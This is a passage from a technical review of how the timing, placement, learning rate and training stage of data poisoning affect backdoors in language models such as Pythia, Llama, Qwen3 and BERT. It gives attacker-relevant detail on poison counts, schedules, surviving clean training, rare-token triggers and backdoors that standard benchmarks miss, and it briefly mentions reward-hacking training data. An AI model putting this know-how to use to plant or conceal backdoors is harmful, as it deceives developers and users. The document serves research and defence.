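The first term is the error on the n_p poisoned examples. The second is the error on the n_c clean examples, which contain the task but not the trait. q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms are the penalties. The model assumes that a is much smaller than c, because the format of a whole task is a strong feature and a name is a weak one, so the student can change its output with a smaller penalty through the task.

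With no clean data, the examples fix only the sum of b_task and b_trig, and the penalties push nearly all of it onto the task. An ordinary chat prompt with the name doesn't contain the number task, so the trait hardly shows. Clean examples of the same task make that attribution costly, because it predicts the trait where there is none. The share of the trait that ends up on the trigger is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

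With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. With unrelated clean data, q is zero and L stays at 0.03. (L is the strength of an association, so it should rise and fall with the ASR but isn't a prediction of it.)

The toy model conflicts with some experimental results. It implies that no amount of poison works alone, but Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, learned the German trait from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones. It also implies that more clean data of the same kind can only help, but in the experiments with 500 poisoned lists, the best rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, and only 0% and 2% with 200,000.

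### Whether the results conflict

The two sets of results are mostly compatible, because the models learn different things from the poisoned examples. The examples in Souly and colleagues' work show the payload directly, with German or gibberish following the trigger. The number lists never contain the German that the researchers later test for, so the student has to apply a weak association to a new kind of prompt.

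An image experiment by Clarke and colleagues separates these two kinds of learning. They put a white patch on handwritten digits from 0 to 4, labelled them all as 7, and trained a small classifier on 500 of them along with correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch almost always made the classifier label new digits from 0 to 4 as 7, with or without extra clean data. But it worked on only 9.8% of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried the patch in the poisoned examples. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 helped the classifier extend the backdoor to these digits, raising the rate to 60.5%.

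The experiments that found a near-constant count also used data with plenty of contrast. A pretraining corpus is almost entirely ordinary text without the trigger, and in the Llama experiments, the researchers matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. When n_c is very large and q is above zero, the toy model reduces to L = 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Under the same illustrative values, going from 100,000 to a million clean examples would raise L only from 0.76 to 0.77. This could plausibly reconcile the findings, but it applies the toy model beyond the experiments that support it. Clarke and colleagues did no pretraining, and nearly all their language-model experiments used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

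The results on the number of poisoned examples per batch are harder to reconcile. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean number lists, batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples never produced the German backdoor, while batches of 256, which held about 1.3 poisoned lists on average, produced it weakly in all three runs. More poisoned examples per batch helped here but made the poison less efficient for Pythia. The Pythia batches held between about 100 and 500 poisoned passages, so the ranges tested in the two experiments don't overlap. The best number may lie between them, or the effect may depend on how strongly each example shows the payload.

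Timing experiments therefore need the same number of poisoned examples in each condition, but this alone doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Moving scattered poisoned examples into a block at the start or end of training also changes how many of them share a gradient step and which clean examples the model sees alongside them.

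## Early and late poisoning during pretraining

A model poisoned halfway through pretraining has already trained on a lot of clean text and will train on about as much again. The earlier text could make a backdoor harder to learn, and the later text could erase it. Researchers have tested the first possibility more thoroughly because anyone can resume training from a saved checkpoint for a few steps. Testing the second requires continuing to the end of the run after adding the poison, which can cost nearly as much as pretraining a model.

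### Learning a backdoor at different checkpoints

Souly and colleagues compared three Pythia checkpoints. The earliest, from step 35,000, had trained on about 73 billion tokens of clean text, and the latest, from step 142,000, almost the end of the run, had trained on about 298 billion. They restored the optimizer's saved state along with the weights to match the original training conditions closely. Then they trained each checkpoint on up to ten batches in which every passage contained the trigger and the switch to German.

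They first held the learning rate at the value that the original schedule reached at step 142,000, the lowest of the three. Averaged over three random seeds, ASR was high after about four poisoned batches at every checkpoint. Training on four times as much clean text beforehand made no clear difference to how quickly the model learned the backdoor.

They then repeated the test using each checkpoint's learning rate from the original run. Roughly the same number of batches was enough, but the results at 35,000 steps were noisier, probably because the learning rate there was higher and each batch moved the weights further. So in a real run, an early block of poison would be about as effective as a late one on average, but its effect would be less predictable.

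The 4,096 passages in those four batches aren't comparable with the 250 documents that produced the gibberish backdoor, because the payloads, models and batch density all differ. Pythia's poisoning involved more texts but fewer gradient steps, four compared with nearly 250 for the scattered documents.

So much poison could also hide an effect of timing. If an early checkpoint needed somewhat more poison than a late one, the difference might show up with a few dozen poisoned passages per batch and disappear with 1,024. The earliest checkpoint was also a quarter of the way through the run, so the test can't rule out a "plasticity window" that closes before then, like the one Liu and colleagues suggested for code.

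The gibberish experiments provide a second, less direct comparison, using a much lighter dose of poison and models trained from scratch. A model trained on 500 scattered poisoned documents has seen about 250 of them halfway through its run, while a model trained on only 250 reaches that count near the end. At equal counts, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the model reached that count early or late, most consistently in larger models. However, the documents in the 500-document runs were also twice as close together, so position in the run wasn't the only difference.

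### How clean pretraining changes a backdoor

To see whether a backdoor lasts, Souly and colleagues took the checkpoint at 142,000 steps, trained it on five fully poisoned batches, and then continued with clean data to the end of the original schedule. This added 995 clean steps, or about 2 billion tokens. ASR fell slowly, and roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps:

ASR(t) ≈ A − B log₁₀ t

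t is the number of clean steps since poisoning, and A and B are constants. Each tenfold increase in clean steps removes the same number of percentage points. A backdoor that lost 10 points between the 1st and 10th clean steps would lose another 10 by the 100th and another 10 by the 1,000th. Most of the loss therefore comes soon after poisoning, and each further point takes longer to remove.

Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. During clean pretraining, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while the backdoor weakened but remained partly effective.

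This makes the backdoor harder to find, because a tester is much less likely to set it off with a phrase that only resembles the trigger. Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning earlier gives an attacker an advantage, since clean training has time to make the backdoor more specific to its trigger before anyone tests the finished model. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged, and after the 995 clean steps, the model's scores on eight standard benchmarks were all within one percentage point of the original model's.

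This advantage may not apply to an attacker who posts on the web. When Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean passages in other runs, near-trigger accuracy stayed high from the beginning. The imprecision seems to come from training on several batches with no clean passages, and poison scattered across the web would never be concentrated that way. A web attacker's backdoor might therefore be precise from the start, wherever the poison falls in the run.

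A separate test started from the halfway checkpoint and compared three mixtures of poisoned and clean data, which differed in how many poisoned passages each batch held and how often poisoned batches appeared. All three backdoors had an ASR near 100% when clean pretraining began, but they decayed differently, and two of the ASR curves crossed. Souly and colleagues had only three mixtures to compare, so they don't say what makes a backdoor last, but they suggest that persistence may not be a single property that one number can capture.

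Because the curves cross, a developer who finds a backdoor in an intermediate checkpoint and sees it weaken over the next few hundred steps can't safely use that early drop to predict how strong the backdoor will be at the end of the run.

### What happens to early poison over a full run

The checkpoint test shows how easily a model learns a backdoor at each point in pretraining, but not whether an early backdoor lasts through the rest of a full run. A model poisoned at step 35,000 would have 108,000 steps left, and Souly and colleagues report no clean training after poisoning at that checkpoint. They followed backdoors from the halfway checkpoint for about 3,000 steps, or 4% of the 72,000 remaining.

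If the logarithmic curve holds far beyond the measured range, it suggests how a backdoor might fade over longer clean training. Suppose, for illustration, that a backdoor starts at 100% and loses 10 points with each tenfold increase in clean steps. It would be at 70% after 1,000 steps and about 50% after 108,000, so the last 107,000 steps would weaken it less than the first 1,000.

There are two reasons to distrust this extrapolation. The decay was measured at the very end of pretraining, when the learning rate was at its lowest, so 1,000 clean steps in the middle of a run would move the weights further. A logarithmic fit over 1,000 steps also may not hold for longer periods, and it must eventually fail because the formula would predict a negative ASR.

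The gibberish runs give some evidence that the effects of poison last for a while in the middle of pretraining. Souly and colleagues scattered 250 documents through the 260 billion tokens of their largest run, leaving an average gap of about a billion tokens between documents. If a billion clean tokens had erased everything the model learned from a document, the effects could never have added up to a working backdoor. The smallest model needed a similar number of documents, even though the average gap in its standard run was only about 48 million tokens. So either forgetting between documents must have been slow, or the larger model must have learned enough more from each document to make up for it. Neither explanation settles whether a backdoor would survive if all the poison came in the first tenth of the run.

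A direct test would put the same poisoned documents near the start of one full run and near the end of another, then measure the attack success rate immediately after the last poisoned document and again at the end of training.

### Even and escalating schedules

Poisoned examples can be spread through pretraining instead of concentrated in one block. With an even schedule, they appear at regular intervals, which is close to what shuffling produces. With an escalating schedule, they are rare at first and become steadily more common, which could happen if a developer gave more weight to a poisoned source as training went on.

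In one common form of escalation, the total number of poisoned examples seen grows as the square of progress. If N is the number of examples in the whole run and f is the fraction of the run completed, then:

P(f) = N f²

The model has trained on half the poison when f² = 1/2, or f ≈ 0.71, so the other half comes in the last 29% of training.

| Share of run completed | Poison seen, even schedule | Poison seen, escalating schedule |
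|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 25% | 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 71% | 71% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

After a poisoned example, an average of half the run remains on the even schedule and a third on the escalating schedule. If forgetting is as slow as the logarithmic curve implies, this difference would have little effect on the final ASR.

Two studies of models trained on biological sequences used escalating poisoning schedules, but neither shows an effect of schedule at equal exposure. Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*, compared escalating and even schedules in protein models. The backdoor worked on most triggered prompts after 200 to 1,000 poisoned examples with the escalating schedule, and after roughly 5,000 to 12,500 with the even one. Because the evenly poisoned runs had ten times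 as much poison in total (117,629 examples against 11,723), this difference does not establish an advantage for late poisoning.

Because of this difference, the same number of poisoned examples falls at very different points in the two runs. A model on the even schedule has seen 5,000 poisoned examples after 4% of training, while one on the escalating schedule reaches 200 after about 13%. The models on the escalating schedule had therefore received about three times as much training when their backdoors appeared, and Koilakos and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why they needed fewer examples. A model in the first few percent of training may be too undeveloped to learn much from poison. This would be an effect of timing, but the experiment can't separate it from the effects of different poison rates. By the end of training, ASR was between 94% and 100% in every run, too close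 to the maximum to reveal a difference between schedules.

In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report results from their DNA experiments only for schedules that put more poison late in training. They warn that the models might need more poison on an even or front-loaded schedule, because more clean training would follow the poison. This is a reasonable expectation, but they didn't test it.

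### A theory of poison influence over time

Halder and colleagues propose a mathematical account of how poison's influence changes during pretraining. Like their experiments, it concerns damage to a model's predictions on clean text rather than attack success, but it may explain why the effects of old poison fade slowly.

The theory starts from a late checkpoint and assumes that the loss around it has the shape of a bowl in many dimensions. The bowl is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Let λ be the curvature in one direction, with larger values for steeper directions. If the training data push the weights steadily in that direction for a time T, the weights move by an amount proportional to:

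(1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

In a steep direction, the exponential soon vanishes and the weights settle after moving a short distance, 1/λ. In a nearly flat direction, the expression is close to T, so the weights keep moving for as long as training continues, and a weak push can eventually move them far.

A second assumption is that nearly flat directions are fairly common. More precisely, 1/λ has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the share of directions with 1/λ above τ falls only as a power of τ. Halder and colleagues found numerical support for this in a 168-million-parameter model trained on 3 billion tokens, although their estimates were unreliable over part of the range.

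They then describe the shift that poison causes in the weights as the poison rate multiplied by ψ(T), which has two parts:

ψ(T) = e^(−H₀T) ψ_in + ψ_f(T)

ψ_in is the shift already present at the checkpoint because of earlier poison. H₀ is a matrix that contains the curvatures, so the exponential shrinks this old shift quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones. ψ_f is the new shift that builds up from poison seen after the checkpoint.

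Under these assumptions, the influence of the old shift decays as a power of time, T^(−β_in), while the influence of the new one grows as T^γ, with β_in and γ both positive. The old influence decays exponentially in each direction, but fastest in steep directions. What remains lies increasingly in flat directions, so the total shrinks more and more slowly. The new influence grows because longer training lets the poison move the weights along more of the flat directions.

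The total damage needn't grow steadily. One component comes from the interaction between poison and whatever the model hasn't yet learned from clean data. The theory assumes that the model learns the clean data faster than poison builds up, so this component shrinks during training. Another component comes from the poison alone and grows. They are equal at a time that depends on the poison rate ε:

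T_ε ∝ ε^(−1/(β+γ))

Here β describes how quickly the unlearned part of the clean data shrinks. At lower poison rates, the damage can keep falling for longer before it starts to rise. Halder and colleagues expect this pattern mainly in larger models. In smaller models, they think a mismatch between training and evaluation data dominates and the damage grows throughout.

Old influence decays slowly, as did the ASR that Souly and colleagues measured, and both fall more early on than later. But with each tenfold increase in time, a power law multiplies the remaining influence by a constant factor, whereas a logarithmic decline subtracts a constant amount from ASR. The two curves can be hard to tell apart over 995 steps. Influence and ASR are also different quantities, since a small shift in the weights could leave ASR almost unchanged or be just enough to stop the backdoor from working.

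The theory keeps the poison rate constant, so longer training brings more poisoned text as well as more time for it to act. The growth of new influence therefore doesn't prove that late poison is stronger. The theory doesn't compare early and late placement of a fixed number of examples, or establish whether a backdoor lies mostly in steep directions, where clean training would erase it quickly, or in flat ones, where it would linger. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their exactly solvable model and real language-model training depends on hypotheses not yet established.

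### Poison in mid-training

The question of timing is more practical for mid-training, because an attacker may be able to influence which pages developers select for it. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poison persists differently in such phases. They based their pipeline on the Olmo 3 recipe but went straight from pretraining to supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether it does.

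The Pythia experiments provide only indirect evidence on whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives clean mid-training, and on whether a backdoor planted during mid-training lasts longer than one from pretraining.

Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, nearly 50 times as many as the clean training that followed the poisoned batches at Pythia's last checkpoint. If a backdoor kept losing the same number of points with each tenfold increase in clean training, it would lose less than twice that number over the extra training. But mid-training changes the data mixture, whereas Pythia's clean data came from the same mixture as before. The new data could push the weights in new directions and disrupt the backdoor more, or they could have little effect on it because they almost never contain the trigger.

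A low learning rate is unlikely to protect much against poison introduced during mid-training. Even at the lowest of the three rates, Pythia learned the German backdoor in about four fully poisoned batches, although a few scattered poisoned documents would be a much weaker exposure.

Poison introduced this late would also have less clean text after it. In a run like Olmo 3's, a document at the midpoint of pretraining is followed by about 3 trillion more tokens before mid-training begins. A document in the middle of mid-training is followed by only 50 billion more tokens in that stage and 50 or 100 billion in the long-document stage, which is 20 to 30 times less clean text before post-training starts. On a logarithmic forgetting curve, a backdoor weakens by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in clean text, so the later poison would avoid only about one and a half of those losses. If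 forgetting is faster, the difference could determine whether the backdoor survives to post-training.

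## Early, late and mixed poisoning during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs are short enough that researchers can poison them at any point and still train to the end. Souly and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a backdoor that makes the model comply with requests it should refuse. Their datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples mixed harmless examples, poisoned examples, and harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. They trained the model on each dataset for one pass, in batches of 32, at a constant learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵.

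The researchers compared three arrangements of the training examples. In the mixed runs, they shuffled all the examples together. In the early runs, the poisoned examples and the refusals came first as a block, followed by the harmless examples. In the late runs, the block came last. Because the refusals stayed with the poisoned examples, even a concentrated block taught the model both when to comply and when to refuse. The researchers repeated most conditions five times, took the median, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer complied.

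Mixed poison worked best with both dataset sizes. Late poison was about as effective with roughly 100 or more poisoned examples, but failed with fewer. Early poison had lost most of its effect by the end of the run. In one successful attack, a model trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered requests, with 100% clean accuracy and 93% near-trigger accuracy.

A supplier of fine-tuning data therefore loses nothing when a developer shuffles the dataset, because shuffling produces the most effective of the three arrangements.

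### Why 20 examples worked early but not late

Souly and colleagues also report that 20 poisoned examples were enough at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. This seems to contradict the finding that early poison mostly fails.

The two results are compatible if they describe different moments in the run. The model learns the backdoor from an early block of 20 examples, and the harmless examples that follow then remove much of it, though Souly and colleagues infer that some remains. When the same 20 examples come at the end, the model never learns the backdoor properly, so its ASR is low even though no clean data follow. Late poison is more persistent but harder to learn from, although this difficulty mostly disappears with 100 examples.

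They call this path dependence, meaning that the same examples can produce different models depending on their order in training. The early and late runs differ only in whether the harmless fine-tuning comes before or after the poison, so the researchers conclude that harmless fine-tuning beforehand makes the backdoor harder to learn. Results from the two dataset sizes support this, because late poison needed fewer examples in the 1,000-example runs than in the 10,000-example runs, where much more harmless training came first.

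The cause is unknown. Souly and colleagues suggest that harmless fine-tuning moves the weights to a point from which the payload is harder to learn, but say they have no good explanation.

Fine-tuning may have made the model more inclined to refuse. In a side test using harmless questions that sound harmful, the original Llama refused 6% of them, and a copy fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without poison refused 29%. But the fine-tuning data may have included refusals, so this doesn't show that harmless examples alone would have the same effect.

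The optimizer may also contribute to path dependence. AdamW and similar optimizers scale each step using running averages of earlier gradients. These averages are normally empty at the start of fine-tuning, but by the end they reflect hundreds of batches of mostly harmless data, so the same poisoned batch can move the weights by a different amount. In the number-list experiments of Clarke and colleagues, Gemma-3-4b-it learned the backdoor behavior, answering in German, when they trained its LoRA adapters with AdamW, but never when they used plain gradient steps without this scaling. Resetting the optimizer just before a late block of poison would test whether it contributes to path dependence.

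Chance could also explain some of the difference. Twenty poisoned examples and 20 matching refusals fill only one and a quarter batches, so the model has to learn the backdoor in about two gradient steps. Pallakonda and colleagues found that results that close to the threshold can vary a lot between runs. A median of five runs is more reliable than a single run but still leaves considerable uncertainty.

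In Llama, previous clean training made a difference with 20 poisoned examples but a much smaller one with 100. This also makes it more plausible that the large amount of poison in the Pythia checkpoint test hid an effect of timing. However, Llama's harmless examples were a new kind of data and may have changed the model more than Pythia's clean text, which came from the same mixture throughout.

### Why mixed poison works best

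Mixing poisoned examples throughout the dataset spreads them over many more gradient steps than putting them in one block. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples, trained in batches of 32, contains 100 poisoned examples and 100 matching refusals. In a block, these 200 examples fit into about seven batches. If the developer shuffles the dataset, the 100 poisoned examples land in about 86 of its 313 batches. With 20 poisoned examples, shuffling increases the number of batches from about two to about 19.

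Souly and colleagues suggested that Pythia needs a certain number of sequential steps on poisoned data. If Llama does too, that would favour mixed poison, but it can't explain why 20 examples worked early and failed late, because the early and late blocks have the same number of steps.

Mixing also places clean examples alongside poisoned ones, and some models need this contrast to connect a behaviour with its trigger. Besides the number lists and bird names, Clarke and colleagues tested this with examples of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a task's scoring rule without doing the task properly. The trigger was a system prompt in each poisoned example that requested this behaviour. They then asked the trained model unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, such as harmful advice.

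Training Qwen3-8B on the poisoned examples alone raised the share of misaligned answers under the trigger prompt from 4.3% to 6.7%. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. Every run used 970 examples and the same number of steps, so extra training doesn't explain the increase. Replacing the normal answers with general instruction data gave 9.7%, and replacing them with school mathematics problems gave 6.0%, which is no higher than the rate with poisoned examples alone. These figures are averages of the highest rate reached in each of three runs, so they may overstate the rates at the end of training.

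Contrast probably explains little of the Llama result, because the early and late blocks already contained the most relevant clean examples, the refusals, and mixing added only harmless conversation. Clarke and colleagues changed the dataset's contents rather than its order, so their results don't show how a concentrated block would compare with shuffled poison.

### How the learning rate changes the result

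The runs described so far used a constant learning rate, but developers often lower the rate during fine-tuning. Under linear decay from 5×10⁻⁵ to zero, the learning rate after a fraction f of the run is:

η(f) = 5×10⁻⁵ × (1 − f)

Souly and colleagues repeated the ordering experiment with a linearly decreasing learning rate. If the rate falls to zero, an example seen 95% of the way through training gets a rate of 2.5×10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the initial value. Under the same assumption, the table gives the average rate for a block of 200 examples in a dataset of 10,000 and compares the results.

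| Placement | Average rate under decay | Result at a constant rate | Result under decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.95×10⁻⁵ | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |
| Mixed | 2.5×10⁻⁵ | Most effective | Most effective |
| Late | 5×10⁻⁷ | Effective with about 100 poisoned examples | Ineffective |

Under decay, the average learning rate in the late block is about a hundredth of that in the early block. Souly and colleagues think late poison failed under this schedule because the training steps were so small. Mixed poison succeeded with similar numbers of examples under both schedules, probably because many of its examples came while the learning rate was high.

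Linear learning rate decay also makes the clean data after an early poisoned block less disruptive to the backdoor, because the learning rates of the later steps add up to about half of what they would at a constant rate. Early poison still mostly failed, so even this reduced clean training was enough to weaken the backdoor.

Other experiments varied the learning rate but not the position of the poison. On datasets of 10,000 examples, Llama needed more poisoned examples at lower constant rates. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments with the German backdoor, lowering the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number needed from 20 to 90, a factor of 4.5, so extra examples can partly make up for smaller steps. If the same relationship held for Llama, a hundredfold drop in the rate would raise the number needed about twelvefold. This is a rough extrapolation from two values in a different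 model, but it suggests why 100 late examples would no longer be enough.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a study of task-specific poisoning, found an even sharper effect of learning rate. It trained 36 pairs of models, using the same poisoned data within each pair but a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ for one model and 1×10⁻⁵ for the other. At the higher rate, 16 of the attacks counted as successful, with ASRs from 61% to 90%. None did at the lower rate. Doubling the number of poisoned examples from 50 to 100 had a much smaller effect, raising the successes at the higher rate from 7 of 18 to 9 of 18. Counting successes exaggerates the contrast between learning rates if some of the other models fell just short of the threshold. For half the pairs, the study also couldn't confirm that the random seeds matched.

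### Evidence from the placement of clean data

The learning rate also complicates research on when to use high-quality data in training. Several studies compare a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve for most of the run, with a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes WSD as raising the rate to a peak, holding it there, and then lowering it linearly to zero. The study found that data ordering helps most with schedules that, like WSD, end in a decay phase.

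The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) tested WSD and cosine schedules, each with and without a larger share of curated data in the last 10% of training. The extra curated data gave the best benchmark score of the four runs when used with WSD, but slightly lowered the score with a cosine schedule. The report conjectures that a model needs time to adapt to a new data mixture, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this.

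In the report's comparison of schedules, the learning rate peaked at 10⁻³ and ended at 10⁻⁴. With those values, a cosine schedule would have fallen to about 1.2×10⁻⁴ by the start of the last tenth of training, while WSD would still be at its peak. Late poison should therefore be more effective under WSD than under cosine or linear decay, at least if it arrives early in the decay phase. Nobody seems to have tested this with a backdoor, and a model may learn a narrow association between trigger and payload faster than it adapts to a new data mixture.

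*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) offers a way to measure how well a model retains data from each part of a run. After training ends, researchers compute the final model's loss on every batch it trained on, in the original order:

L_re(t) = loss of the final model on the batch from step t

A low value means the final model still fits that batch well. Averaging over batches reduces the effect of some texts being easier than others, so the curve depends mainly on position and the learning-rate schedule.

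The study tested whether such a curve identifies the best place for useful data. For each schedule, it trained ten 610-million-parameter models, each with the same 5 billion tokens in a different tenth of the run. The best placement was where L_re was lowest. An attacker or auditor could use the same curve to estimate which part of a run would retain poison best, although a backdoor could decay differently from the average batch. A model that fits a batch slightly better also won't necessarily produce the payload.

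### How much clean data removes early poison

In a longer experiment, Souly and colleagues first trained Llama on a block of poisoned examples and refusals, then kept training it on harmless data. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

The caption to this result equates 100,000 examples with "32k steps", but at the stated batch size of 32, 100,000 examples take only 3,125 steps. The caption probably should have given about 3,200. The number of examples is the safer figure for comparisons with other experiments, because 32,000 steps at that batch size would mean about a million examples.

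A much smaller amount of clean data can remove most of a backdoor's effect. In the runs with 1,000 examples, only 800 harmless examples, or 25 steps, followed an early block of 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals, yet the poison was mostly ineffective by the end. The German backdoor in Pythia lasted longer, and its large amount of poisoned data, low learning rate and unchanged data mixture could all have contributed.

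The harmless examples used to fine-tune Llama didn't contradict the backdoor, since they didn't teach the model to refuse triggered requests. Clean data can still weaken a backdoor if its gradients happen to push against the weights that support the backdoor. The order of later clean stages may matter less than the position of the poison. When Cui and colleagues swapped the order of two clean fine-tuning stages, one on film reviews and the other on mathematics and programming, the attack success rate of their specially chosen trigger barely changed.

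A backdoor can also fade while the poison is still in the training data. In most of the runs where Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights on number lists, the rate of German answers rose and then fell to 0% in later epochs, although the poisoned lists appeared in every epoch. So a low final ASR doesn't always mean that the poison came too early.

### Poisoning more than one stage

No direct replication of the Llama ordering experiment seems to have appeared in 2026. The closest work is *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, in which Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the order of whole training stages. They poisoned SFT, later preference training, or both, in Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. The payload was again compliance with harmful requests.

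The SFT data contained 4,500 refusals and 20,000 general instructions. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an ASR above 90% after SFT. Preference training on clean data then reduced the ASR to nearly zero, so an attacker who poisoned only the SFT data would appear to have failed.

Poisoning both stages was much more effective. When the second stage was DPO, the attacker poisoned it by swapping the preferred and rejected answers for some prompts that contained the trigger. On its own, this attack needed to affect 2% of the preference pairs to reach 100% ASR in the smallest Qwen3 model. If 0.5% of the refusals in SFT (about 22 examples) had already been poisoned, swapping 1% of the pairs raised ASR to nearly 100%. This combination also raised ASR faster than putting the whole 1.5% into DPO.

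Splitting poison between stages, like mixing it through a single run, exposes the model to it over a longer period. But the comparison doesn't hold the number of poisoned examples fixed. The 1.5% budget is the sum of a percentage of the SFT refusals and a percentage of the preference pairs, and the same percentage represents different numbers of examples if the datasets differ in size. The two stages also use different losses, so one poisoned SFT example isn't equivalent to one swapped pair.

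The interaction was stronger with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scores the language model's answers. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's preference pairs had little effect alone, but produced a working backdoor when the attacker had also poisoned 2% of the refusals in SFT.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates the SFT backdoor without removing it. The combined attacks are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because the backdoor was still active when the poisoned preference training began. The later poison might therefore have maintained the backdoor instead of reviving it. Showing that a hidden trace survives would require completing clean preference training before adding poison.

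*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) comes closer to that test. It removed backdoors from models in several ways, including fine-tuning, then trained the models on the same kind of poison again. Almost every removal method left the model easier to poison a second time, although the fine-tuned models were never the most vulnerable.

In Llama, harmless fine-tuning made a backdoor harder to learn, but those models had never had the backdoor. Both results could be correct if harmless fine-tuning makes a new backdoor harder to learn but leaves traces of an old one. To check, researchers could poison one copy of Llama early in fine-tuning and leave another unpoisoned, fine-tune both on harmless data until their ASRs are near zero, and then train each on the same 20 poisoned examples at the same learning rate. A higher ASR in the first copy would mean that it had kept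 some effect of the early poison that its near-zero ASR didn't reveal.

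## Triggers stored in the embedding of a single token

Clean training can't erase the part of a backdoor stored in weights that the training never changes. The most likely place to find such weights is the embedding of a rare token, because a token's row in the embedding table is used only when that token appears, while every text passes through the model's inner layers.

### Why a row can survive clean training

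Let Eᵢ be the row for token i, and let xₜ be the vector that the model looks up at position t in a batch. Wherever token i appears, xₜ = Eᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient for the row is a sum over those positions only:

∂J/∂Eᵢ = Σ ∂J/∂xₜ, over positions t that contain token i

If the token isn't in the batch, the sum has no terms and the gradient is exactly zero. A plain gradient step then leaves the row unchanged at any learning rate, so if the token is missing from the whole dataset, training never changes the row.

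The more training follows, the rarer the token has to be. SST-2, a set of short film reviews used in much of this research, has roughly 610,000 words of training text. A token that makes up one in ten million words of similar text has about a 94% chance of not appearing in it. In 100 billion tokens of mid-training, the amount used for Olmo 3, the same token would appear about 10,000 times. Rarity therefore protects the token's embedding row much better through a small fine-tuning run than through mid-training or the rest of pretraining.

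There are also ways for a row to change when its token never appears. One is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large. In AdamW, with a decay coefficient w, each step multiplies the row by (1 − ηw). At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay of 0.1, 10,000 steps give:

(1 − 10⁻⁵ × 0.1)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99

The row ends up about 1% shorter and points in the same direction, so the change should hardly matter. Over a long pretraining run, the effect can be large. With a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning-rate schedule like Olmo 3's, a row that received no gradient from the midpoint of pretraining onward would shrink to less than 1% of its length by the end, unless the developer exempted embeddings from decay.

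Some optimizers add the weight decay term to the gradient before rescaling the gradient. For the embedding of a token absent from the training data, that term is the whole gradient, and rescaling can turn a tiny decay towards zero into a full-sized step.

Momentum is another exception. Adam-type optimizers update weights using running averages of past gradients, so a token's row keeps moving for a while after the token last appeared. If the average keeps 90% of its value at each step, a common setting, about nine-tenths of the movement caused by one appearance comes in later batches. This matters when clean data follow poison within a single run, but in a new run momentum doesn't move the row of a token that the new data don't contain.

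The third exception applies to models that use the same table for input and output. Such a model scores token i as the next token by multiplying Eᵢ with the final layer's vector hₜ, which adds a second gradient:

Σ (pₜ(i) − yₜ(i)) hₜ, over all positions t

Here pₜ(i) is the probability that the model gives to token i, and yₜ(i) is 1 if token i is the actual next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that never appears, yₜ(i) is always 0 but pₜ(i) never is, so every batch gives the row a small gradient. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so even a small gradient can move the row a long way if it keeps the same direction.

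### Why an unchanged row isn't enough

A row contributes to a backdoor only through the layers that read it, and clean training changes those layers. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, give an approximation that makes this precise. Let P be the loss on triggered inputs, which is low when the backdoor works. One clean step changes it by about:

ΔP ≈ −η (∇P · ∇J)

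The dot product sums contributions from every weight in the model. The trigger's row contributes nothing because ∇J is zero there, but the other weights still contribute. If their total is negative, the clean step raises P and weakens the backdoor. The model might therefore stop producing the payload even though the trigger's vector is unchanged.

### Attacks on BERT

Three studies from 2020 and 2021 tested how much of a backdoor an attacker can protect in this way. All three used BERT, a small language model from Google that users typically fine-tune to classify text. The attacker publishes an altered copy, and a user then fine-tunes all of its weights on clean data. The studies measured ASR as how often the trigger changed a text's label to the one the attacker chose.

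Kurita and colleagues were the first to design such an attack to account for the user's later fine-tuning. They used five short letter strings as triggers, all rare in a large collection of books. They avoided common words because they expected fine-tuning to overwrite a backdoor attached to one, and ordinary texts to set it off by accident.

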